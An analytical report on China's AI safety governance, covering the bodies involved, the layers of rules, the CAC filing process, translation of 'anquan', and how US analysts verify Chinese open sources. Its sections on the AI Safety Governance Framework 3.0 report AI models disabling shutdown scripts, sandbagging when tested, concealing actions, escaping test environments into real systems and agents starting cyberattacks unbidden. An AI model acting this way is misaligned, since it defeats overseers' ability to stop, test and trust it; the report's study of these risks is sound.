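# China's AI safety institutions and technical standards: what open sources show and how US policy uses it

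## Who governs AI safety in China, and why Washington watches

Communist Party commissions, government ministries, standards committees and state-backed research institutes govern AI safety in China. No single body is in charge, and the country still has no national AI law. These bodies publish a large amount of material, most of it in Chinese, including rules, draft standards, registries of services, speeches and test results. Anyone may lawfully collect it, and analysts outside China use these open sources to work out what Chinese authorities believe about the dangers of AI and what they do about them.

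After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments set out to open a dialogue on AI. US officials have to work out whether Chinese leaders fear the same dangers that Americans do, who in Beijing has the power to act on such fears, and how an outsider would know.

Several parts of the US government need the answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models, including Chinese ones. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026, describes CAISI as the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Other Commerce officials run export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the trade negotiations that gave rise to the AI dialogue, and the State Department's arms control bureau has a natural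 claim on part of the agenda. The National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies assess what adversaries can do. Members of Congress also use the material, sometimes to support their own arguments. In 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, announced plans to regulate AI, he called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation". Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) quotes the line as an example of Chinese rules being used in an American argument while few people read them.

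### Who does what in Beijing

The Party holds political authority. Its Politburo sets priorities, and in April 2025 it held its first session devoted to AI since 2018, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Below the Politburo, Party commissions steer whole policy fields, and some ministries also serve as a commission's office.

Matt Sheehan's later piece, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, is the clearest guide to the rest, though he offers what it says about turf wars as informed speculation. In his account, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces most of the binding rules on algorithms and AI. It is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, whose chairman, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff, so its warnings can reach the top leadership quickly. The National Development and Reform Commission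 (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries. The leadership gave it this role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced the decision.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. It also makes its own rules. In April 2026 it led nine other departments in issuing measures on ethics review, as CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reported. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the top leadership on scientific trends and funds major projects. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad, and its arms control department coordinates its work on AI, but Asia Society notes that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies at home. The Ministry of Public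 Security polices companies' network security and investigates cybercrime. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

Any account of who governs AI safety in China goes out of date quickly. On 6 November 2026 the legislature removed Li Lecheng as minister of the MIIT and, in the same sitting, ratified the agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

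Lower-level bodies hold most of the technical knowledge. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which the CAC guides, writes most of China's AI safety standards and now has a working group dedicated to them. CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, helps the CAC with assessments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the MIIT, tests models, as do several other institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of these institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

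Asia Society's analysts call the result an "expertise-authority gap": the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model have no power to give orders, which rests with people who lack that knowledge. They find the same gap in Washington. Because of this gap, the most technically informed public Chinese writing about AI risk tends to come from the people with the least power to act on it.

### From law to framework

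Kwan Yee Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk for Concordia AI, describes Chinese AI policy as layers running from binding rules down to voluntary standards. An English headline about "new Chinese AI rules" may refer to any of them. From hardest to softest, they are:

- A law comes from the National People's Congress, the legislature, or from its Standing Committee. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, as AI Safety in China reported, but the clause created no new legal requirements.
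- A regulation, in the strict Chinese sense, comes from the State Council, China's cabinet. English writers use the word much more loosely.
- A departmental measure comes from the CAC or a ministry, often several together, and binds companies. Almost everything that English writers call China's "AI regulations" is of this kind, including the rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), on synthetic images and video (2022) and on generative AI (2023).
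- A mandatory national standard (GB) fixes technical details that companies must follow, such as how to label AI-generated content.
- A recommended national standard (GB/T) is voluntary on paper.
- Technical guidance comes from a standards committee and has less formal weight still. The law firm HSF Kramer lists an example from August 2023, a TC260 practice guide on marking AI-generated content.
- A non-binding framework sets out risks and suggested remedies. The main one is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version.

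A document's formal rank is a poor guide to its practical force, because documents can be upgraded and because officials rely on some that are nominally optional. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on the safety of generative AI. It became a draft national standard by May, and the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the final version, appeared in April 2025. As a GB/T standard, it is voluntary. But according to its introduction, it supports the registration and testing of AI services, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to treat it as compulsory. It is less clear how strictly officials apply it, and the text's American translators doubted that the tougher clauses are enforceable in such a competitive industry.

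China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing a draft, but in November 2026 an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, was still promising to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Several groups of Chinese legal scholars have written model laws. These have no legal effect, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out, though foreign readers sometimes mistake them for government bills. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the delay is partly deliberate, since after the generative AI rules the CAC held back from new binding measures and kept its influence through TC260 and the Framework. Chinese regulators have not given up binding rules altogether. In 2026 they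 finalised a measure on AI "companions" that bans virtual partner services for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

### How a filing works

Filing (备案, *bei'an*) is how the CAC assesses and registers a generative AI service before its public launch. It grew out of the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which created an online registry for any algorithm able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. The developer tells the regulator which datasets it used and how it trained and deployed the algorithm, and completes a risk self-assessment. The CAC then publishes a shortened version of successful filings. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it.

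Generative AI services face a further assessment, based on the recommended standard. The company compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which must cover 31 listed risks, and updates it every month. Testers then sample the model's answers, and at least 90 percent must be free of all 31 risks. If more than 5 percent of a sample from a training data source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. Newer rules also require companies to attach proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Under these newer rules, providers of AI companions must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, according to a legal blog at the University of Cologne.

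Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, says no model can launch legally in China without a CAC filing. This gives regulators leverage over companies that few governments have. But the requirement has a limit that matters for the gravest risks, because the standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public. A laboratory that trains a very capable model and keeps it for internal use offers no such service, so regulators would not learn about the model through the filing procedure.

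### One word, four dangers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so English translators must choose one or write both. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) titled the 2025 standard *Basic Safety Requirements*. The Chinese drafters' own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service."

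The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) lists violations of "socialist core values" first in its appendix on "main safety risks", and the first item under that heading is incitement to subvert state power. An American reader would not expect this from either "security requirements" or "safety requirements". They would take the first phrase to mean protection against hackers and data theft, perhaps with a national security purpose. If they read "safety requirements" instead, they would expect something closer to CAISI's tests of whether a model might do serious harm, and may well conclude that Chinese regulators already share that concern.

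CSET's translators explain in a footnote that they chose "safety" because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. But their headnote says the draft's main purpose is to stop content the Party objects to, in which they include hate speech and copyright infringement as well as criticism of one-party rule. The two notes are hard to reconcile. Other translations handle the ambiguity differently. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* keeps both words, separated by a slash. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security," although the text soon discusses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking, which most English speakers would associate with safety. When Wang promised in November 2026 to build *anquan* standards for the whole life cycle of AI, the phrase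 alone did not show whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security."

It is more useful to ask which of four main concerns a passage addresses. Content control means keeping a model from producing text or images that the authorities forbid. Cybersecurity means protecting the system itself, for instance from backdoors in a model or flaws in its code; the 2024 draft also included the continuity of chip supplies. Misuse means using a working system to do harm, as when a terrorist seeks help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it.

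Reducing one of these dangers may not reduce another. A chatbot that refuses every question about Taiwan may still explain how to grow a pathogen. Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes, and two replied with boilerplate about the government's good work and named no programmes. A set of sample test questions marketed as a supplement to the standard lists Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity", so the evasive answers would count as safe by that measure.

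Colville takes this as a warning against assuming that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging, and names Sheehan among those who see convergence. But their views are closer than that suggests. Colville describes what regulators enforce now, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, agree that control of political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and expect it to remain so. They add that misuse and loss of control, which regulators may act on next, have begun to appear in the advisory documents from which later standards come.

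### What officials say and what they believe

In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" of AI if governments were slow to regulate, according to a news summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). The remark poses no translation problem, but it is evidence only of what a Chinese premier was willing to say to an international audience. A speech does not directly reveal risk perception, which is what a person or institution actually believes about how likely and how serious a danger is. Li may have been voicing a real fear, making the case for Chinese leadership in global AI governance, or both.

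Analysts have some ways to judge whether Chinese statements on AI safety are sincere. One is to ask whom a statement was for. Sheehan and Singer point out that the CAC released version 2.0 of the Framework at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where it could have had a foreign audience. They take that as a reason to think it reflects real Chinese thinking, though they grant that an official English translation came out alongside it. Another is to look for acts that an insincere party would be less likely to take because they sacrifice money, speed or freedom of action. Holding back a profitable model would be stronger evidence than talking about catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* examines whether CnAISDA marks a national commitment or is mostly talk. In late 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that China weighed development more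 heavily than risk, in rhetoric and in practice.

A TC260 drafter, a CAC official and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee may hold quite different views of the same danger, so "Beijing" is too broad a label for them. Asia Society argues that the officials who matter most are those who can explain frontier AI to Xi and shape his sense of its risks, and that some of them rarely meet foreigners.

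## How the information is gathered and checked

Few people in Washington can read these documents in the original Chinese. In *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios*, a statement to a Senate forum, Hannas and Chang (2023) guessed that the United States had "probably fewer than 100" analysts who knew enough Chinese to follow China's science and technology. Everyone else depends on what a few newsletters, think tanks and translation projects put into English, and on how carefully they check it.

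### From a web page to a finding

Monitoring starts with a list of sources, which for AI safety would include the websites of the CAC, the MIIT and TC260, CAICT's research reports, policy and engineering journals, and the WeChat accounts of the main institutes. Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* describes a typical mix of government filings, standards publications, laboratory releases and industry news, summarized every two weeks.

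Analysts next save a copy of each page, because pages change. In 2022 a United Nations human rights report on Xinjiang drew heavily on Chinese government websites. Officials then took down several of those sources and later restored them without the sensitive parts, according to Brussee (2026) in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*. An analyst who had kept only the link would have found a page that looked intact. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to foreign AI safety institutes, gives an archived copy beside most of its links, including links to WeChat posts.

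The next step is translation. *Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and Concordia AI's analysts write "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. CnAISDA calls itself the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but Meinhardt and Webster, in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, translate its Chinese name as the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Their version keeps the Chinese order, with development first, and a reader who ran the Chinese name through translation software might not realise that it was the same body. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference List*, call machine translation "useful but imperfect in many ways". One problem is that software picks either "safety" or "security", so a reader with no Chinese cannot see that there was a choice. Even a perfect translation repeats mistakes in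 the original. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, noticed that a CAICT report described a game between two chatbots as Chinese chess when it was probably ordinary chess.

Analysts also have to work out who wrote a document, because the name on the cover may not show everyone involved. Ding traced that CAICT report's four authors to CAICT itself, an industry alliance, the MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which is China's police ministry. Version 2.0 of the Framework is formally a TC260 document, but according to the CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs reproduced, CNCERT organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies.

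Comparing drafts can reveal changes that no single draft would show. An early draft of TC260's technical document on generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* records that the first draft of the national standard developed from that document did not mention them. The comparison cannot show why. The drafters may have lost interest in those risks or thought them unsuited to a standard for chatbots.

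A finding then needs a second source that rests on its own evidence. Li (2026), in *China's 'Reverse Firewall'*, reported that more than half of Chinese government websites were unreachable from abroad and that about 10 percent blocked foreigners deliberately. Those figures match Brussee's, and Li credits them to a study released in February, the month his article was in circulation, so the two articles provide only one measurement. Li adds that the Central Party School and three ministries had begun blocking foreign visitors, but attributes this to unnamed "technical specialists." He writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely opposed to the Party, so the claim needs confirmation from another source.

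Finally, careful analysts record what they could not find. Just before CnAISDA's launch in February 2025, Meinhardt and Webster reported that its website existed only in English, that they had found few mentions of it on Chinese social media, and that they could not tell who, if anyone, led it. Such notes let later readers see what has changed. They also suggest the institution's intended audience, since a body with an English-only website is probably not trying to instruct Chinese companies.

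### Who does the reading

Hannas and Chang work at CSET, the Georgetown centre whose translations of the generative AI standard appeared earlier, and previously managed the CIA's open-source collection of Chinese scientific material. They describe their job now as monitoring threats from Chinese AI, and people looking for threats tend to choose documents that contain them. DigiChina, at Stanford, publishes translations and commentary by contributors from several organisations. The Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, which produced the study of CnAISDA by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), uses fieldwork as well as documents. Fieldwork can uncover unpublished information, but outsiders cannot check a conversation the way they can check a linked source.

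The newsletters are smaller and quicker. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, funds ChinAI and pays its contributors through voluntary subscriptions. Readers vote on what he translates, so the selection leans towards what English-speaking specialists already care about. They chose the CAICT report over "The People who Resist AI", the article he had hoped they would pick. Geopolitechs links to official texts and published an analysis of the first Framework on the day the Framework came out. It also makes predictions, including one that the new World AI Cooperation Organization would in effect replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Readers have to distinguish a prediction like that from the official announcement printed below it.

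Concordia AI is the hardest source to classify and probably the most useful. It calls itself a social enterprise and has its office in Beijing. It released the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report on 14 July, with an interactive website, and its newsletter covers Chinese policy throughout the year. Its staff meet the people they write about, and have access that an analyst in Washington would struggle to get. Concordia has held a post as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages, and in 2024 it joined CAICT in collecting examples of good safety practice from companies. Its forum in Shanghai in the summer of 2026 featured Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan, a well-connected policy scholar at Tsinghua University.

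The same ties give Concordia reasons to be lenient. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) disclosed in *The State of AI Safety in China* that the organisation had taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, though they said that none of that work bore on the report and that no government funded them. Concordia also has a public position to defend, because its founder, Tse, disputed the American belief that China does not care about AI safety in a Time article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* As a policy adviser based in Beijing, the organisation is presumably also reluctant to accuse the CAC of neglect.

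None of this makes Concordia's facts wrong. The 2024 edition of its report included the unflattering finding that Chinese industry associations worked mainly on content and data security and much less on frontier risks. It is reasonable to trust Concordia on what a text says or who sits on a committee, which others can check, and to be warier of its overall judgments, such as the "growing convergence of views" that the same edition saw among the major powers. That edition covered frontier risks but left out data security and military AI, so it describes the part of Chinese policy that looks most familiar to Western safety researchers.

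These monitors also know one another. Gabriel Wagner helps write Concordia's newsletter and helped compile the *China x AI Reference List*, which recommends Concordia's reports. Its compilers thank Ding, Jason Zhou of Concordia, and Oliver Guest, who co-wrote Carnegie's CnAISDA study. Ng based the talk on policy layers on Concordia's annual report, so the two count as a single source. When several of these people agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, though nothing about these ties is improper.

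Outsiders sometimes read the evidence differently. Singer saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading AI developers in both countries, while China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) stresses how far the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists.

### Grading a document

China-watchers have long ranked official statements by who issued them. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes a ranking by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, which Michael Swaine of Carnegie had published in a footnote. Leaders' speeches and ministry statements rank highest, along with People's Daily editorials, which represent the views of the Party's Central Committee. Articles under pen names rank lower. One such name, "Zhong Sheng", is a pun on "voice of China" and seems to represent the newspaper's international department. Signed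 pieces by scholars rank lower still. The Global Times, a commercial tabloid, has no real authority, but The Guardian once based a headline about China planning to take Taiwan by force on one of its editorials.

The ranking can change. Swaine later moved Zhong Sheng down to the upper end of the non-authoritative sources. But Miller maintains that the premises behind this kind of close reading still hold, despite sweeping changes in the Chinese media.

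Authority alone is not enough for AI policy, where a lowly technical document may shape what companies do more than a grand speech. Three more questions help:

- **Binding force:** must anyone obey the document, either by law or because officials rely on it in practice?
- **Audience:** did the issuer write for Chinese officials and companies, for the Chinese public, or for foreigners?
- **Independence:** does the document add evidence of its own, or does it repeat, or share authors with, something already in the file?

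Here is how three invented documents would fare.

| Document | Authority | Binding force | Audience | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vice premier tells a conference in Shanghai that humans must keep control of AI | High | None | Foreign and Chinese | Original, but press reports of it are copies |
| A TC260 draft standard asks developers to test whether a model resists being shut down | Middling | None yet | Chinese companies and testers | Original, though companies helped to write it |
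| A law professor's essay in a Chinese journal calls for licences to train the largest models | Low | None | Officials and other scholars | The professor's own view, unless he also advises the drafters |

Adding these grades into a single score would be a mistake, because each document is good evidence for a different claim. The speech shows what the leadership will say in front of foreigners, but gives little evidence of what any laboratory must do. The draft is better evidence of what laboratories must do, and would be much better if the final standard kept the clause and the CAC began asking for the test results in filings. The removal of the clause would also be worth recording.

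The essay is the weakest guide to policy, but non-authoritative writing like it shows "the bounds of acceptable policy debate", according to Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist quoted by The China Project. If the journal later deleted the essay, an analyst with a saved copy would know that the professor had gone beyond those bounds. If the professor sits on the TC260 group that wrote the draft, the essay and the draft may reflect one person's opinion rather than two independent signs that China fears uncontrollable AI.

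### Blocked pages, closed databases and closed meetings

The source material has become harder to reach. In November 2025 Brussee tried to load all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 places around the world, allowing each site three attempts of 15 seconds. In Shanghai 91.3 percent of the sites loaded, compared with about two-thirds in Hong Kong and Taiwan and slightly less than half everywhere else.

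Most of those failures were probably not deliberate. Around 8 percent of the sites clearly blocked foreign visitors, and Brussee estimates that the true share is about 10 percent, since some sites that did not respond would also have blocked them. Close to 40 percent timed out. These were mostly local government sites far from China's main internet gateways, which suggests poor connections. Local officials have little reason to improve these connections, because their superiors mark them down for leaks, security breaches and slow loading within China but do not test access from abroad.

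National bodies write most of the rules on AI, and their sites load more reliably than local ones. Even so, the Supreme People's Court has blocked foreign visitors from its Chinese-language site since September 2023. The National People's Congress, which would have to pass any AI law, did the same for three days in May 2024. The blocks are hard to get around because most established VPN services now offer servers only outside China. Analysts who record that a document "could not be found" therefore need to record where they searched from.

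Commercial databases also restricted foreign access. In the spring of 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off foreign users from theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*. Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study* reported that the CAC had been investigating CNKI and had accused it of exposing information about major projects and "key technological trends". This gives the CAC, the regulator that analysts most want to understand, some influence over which sources they can read.

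American researchers' own work may have been part of the reason China restricted access to its data. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* relays a Wall Street Journal report that American studies based on open Chinese data, including CSET's, had alarmed Beijing. CSET confirms that its access to CNKI changed, but relies on the Journal for the reason. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* gives a compatible explanation, that the authorities fear foreigners will use online information to harm China's development or discredit its policies.

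Foreign subscribers later regained some access. By April 2024 they could again download theses, conference proceedings and Chinese standards, according to East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), which the distributor has since updated. But the company database Qichacha cut foreign access in 2022 or 2023, and in late 2025 a rival, Aiqicha, still displayed a notice that visitors from outside the mainland could not use the site. Analysts use such databases to find out who owns a testing firm or backs an association. Scholars of China have learned to immediately download whatever they find, a habit that Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* calls the field's precautionary principle.

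Published documents don't give researchers direct access to closed meetings. When the Politburo discussed AI in April 2025, DigiChina asked several scholars to interpret the published account because they had no other source. Smaller meetings are better documented. Wagner and colleagues point to an article about the opening of a state-funded project, led by Renmin University, on AI legislation. The article gives detailed information about who attended, which shows whom the organisers thought worth inviting, though not what anyone argued.

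### What the US government does itself

American agencies translate a good deal of foreign material but keep most of it internal. According to Tammy Baldwin's office in *Baldwin and Gallagher Push to Create Program to Boost Research into China*, the only organisations with significant money for the work are in the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the public and many policymakers cannot easily see what they produce. During the Cold War, by contrast, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service supplied translations to diplomats, journalists and students.

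Hannas and Chang think access is only part of the problem. They say intelligence agencies treat open sources as support for secret collection, and rank foreign science and technology last among their uses. They contrast this with a Chinese system that has tracked foreign science since 1956 and employs about 100,000 people. The comparison overstates the difference, because the Chinese figure covers a whole profession of information workers and the American figure counts only specialist analysts. Hannas had also been proposing a national open-source centre since 2020. But their argument does not depend on these figures, because the United States cannot decide how fast to develop AI, or how much risk to accept, without knowing how fast China is moving, and most of that information is public.

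They told the Senate forum that committees in both chambers had liked the idea of such a centre but had trouble deciding which agency would own it. Proposals for a public translation service have also stalled. Dawn's *US congressmen reach back into Cold War armoury to counter China* reported that a 2021 House bill would have given one $80 million a year through 2026, but the bill never became law, according to The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers*.

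In April 2024 two of its sponsors, Joaquin Castro and Mike Gallagher, tried again with Senator Baldwin. The announcement from Castro's office, *Castro, Gallagher, Baldwin Introduce Open Translation Center Act* (2024), described a federally funded centre that would publish translations of speeches, proclamations and other documents from China, Russia and elsewhere. The *Open Translation Center Act* cites the Cold War service as its model. Unless another bill absorbed it, the proposal lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone has revived it since. Better translation software has weakened the case for a centre that only translates, but the case for one that saves pages before they disappear and works out who wrote them is stronger than it was in 2021.

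## What official documents say

A single official document mostly shows what its issuer was willing to publish. A series is more useful because someone chose each change between editions. The best Chinese series on AI safety is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding list of risks and remedies that the committee has issued every September since 2024.

### Three versions of the Framework

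All three versions of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* classify the risks of AI, propose technical countermeasures, and then add measures for governments, companies and users. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, according to a copy of the English text from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards (*AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, 2024). Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

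| Danger | Versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1.0 has a scenario in which future AI seeks power. 2.0 adds a sudden leap in intelligence, a principle against loss of control, and emergency shut-off mechanisms. | Present-day cases of models evading control appear among the technology's own flaws. |
| Cyberattack | AI is mainly a tool for human attackers. | An agent may also start an attack by itself while doing a legitimate task. |
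| Biological and chemical misuse | 1.0 mentions easier access to weapons for non-experts. 2.0 asks developers to keep sensitive data out of training. | The governing principles call for shared guidelines on "catastrophic risks" but do not name weapons. |
| Open-weight models | 2.0 introduces the risks of inherited flaws and "malicious models". | Users can strip out safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy. Closed models have faults too. |
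| Agents (systems that act on their own) | No separate class of risk. | A class of their own, and the longest appendix. |

The drafters raised loss of control in version 1.0, writing that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, recounts. In 2.0 they added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first, and they made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. The remedies they proposed included "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer. An expert commentary later posted on the CAC's website explained that the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

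TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the danger of losing control of AI as something that has already happened. Its "inherent" risks, meaning flaws in the technology itself, include models departing from expected behaviour. It states that a model trying to finish a task may break rules, take system privileges without permission, get round safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The framework puts the possibility that AI might escape human control altogether in a separate class, the "derivative" risks that AI creates for society.

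A search of version 3.0 for the Chinese term for loss of control (失控, *shikong*) would miss the entry on deceptive models, which does not use the term. A search of version 2.0 would find a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but this refers to dangerous knowledge reaching terrorists, not to AI systems disobeying people. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reported that Chinese writers had no established definition of the term for AI. It distinguished a system that stops working according to rules or human wishes from people losing the ability to manage it. Counting how often the term appears in Chinese documents would mix these meanings together.

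Version 1.0 warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain weapons. Version 2.0 went further and told developers to exclude sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training. Sheehan and Singer call this passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models inevitably absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. The governing principles of 3.0 are vaguer, but the regulator was still concerned about biological risks. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's newsletter carried the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", where "AIxBio" means AI combined with biology.

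The treatment of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has changed in a way that suits China. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. Its drafters warned that defects in a base model could spread to everything built on it and that criminals could train "malicious models", but they called only for better assessment of inherited flaws. In version 3.0, TC260 adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair all the copies at once. The same entry criticises closed models because the company alone designs the safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. Both criticisms are fair, but the comparison is convenient for Beijing because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese.

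### A close reading of version 3.0

The preface begins with a year of technical progress. Models can plan longer tasks and remember more, and AI is moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". The drafters write that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models optimise their own algorithms and improve recursively, meaning that AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI. They call for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this process will outrun human foresight and control.

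This is a striking statement for a Chinese standards committee to publish, but the Framework recommends little action in response. None of its five governing principles mentions recursive improvement. It advises monitoring the use of AI in AI research but sets no limit on it.

A box on "unintended autonomous behaviour" gives more concrete examples. Some models, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models have also broken out of isolated test environments to raise their scores, and entered real systems outside.

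The drafters credit these cases to "industry reports" and name no company or country. The first closely resembles experiments that Palisade Research, an American group, published in 2025. The last fits the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. A Chinese case was also available by then, since The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a British government testing environment in August. The box is good evidence that the drafters follow and accept foreign safety research, but it does little to show what Chinese laboratories have seen in their own models.

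The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and makes its safety test results harder to trust. China's filing process with the CAC relies partly on sampled answers, so a model that recognised the test could give acceptable answers then and different ones later.

Cyberattacks also feature more prominently than before. The drafters warn that people with little skill can now launch complex attacks using instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. They also warn that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may cross a boundary, form the intention to attack without human direction and carry out the attack, in serious cases causing widespread damage without warning. A second box explains that this can happen because developers give agents access to networks, programs and files, so faulty reasoning can lead directly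 to real actions where isolation and monitoring are weak.

The same part of the Framework complains that uneven AI development is upsetting the balance of cyber capabilities. The day before its release, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Some of the Chinese concern about AI and cyberattacks is presumably about American models working as their operators intend.

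Agents have their own class of risks in 3.0, covering stolen or excessive permissions, misunderstood goals, sabotaged tools and corrupted memory. The appendix on managing them takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. Chinese regulators had already addressed agents earlier in 2026. TC260 published a 90-page report that mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, as AI Safety in China reported. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and stating that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Those guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk beside data poisoning and software flaws, a much more ordinary use of the phrase than the scenario of an AI competing with humanity for power.

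A shorter appendix sets out principles for grading risks. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) noted that version 1.0 sorted risks by type but did not rank them by severity, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which has four levels. Version 1.0 only suggested future rules for systems above some threshold of computing power and reasoning ability. Version 2.0 introduced grading by three factors, which version 3.0 keeps: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely. Regulators are then supposed to match their measures to the grade. A capable agent that runs part of a power grid would presumably rank far above a shop's chatbot. A very capable model that a laboratory uses only in-house is harder to place, because it would score high on intelligence and low on scale.

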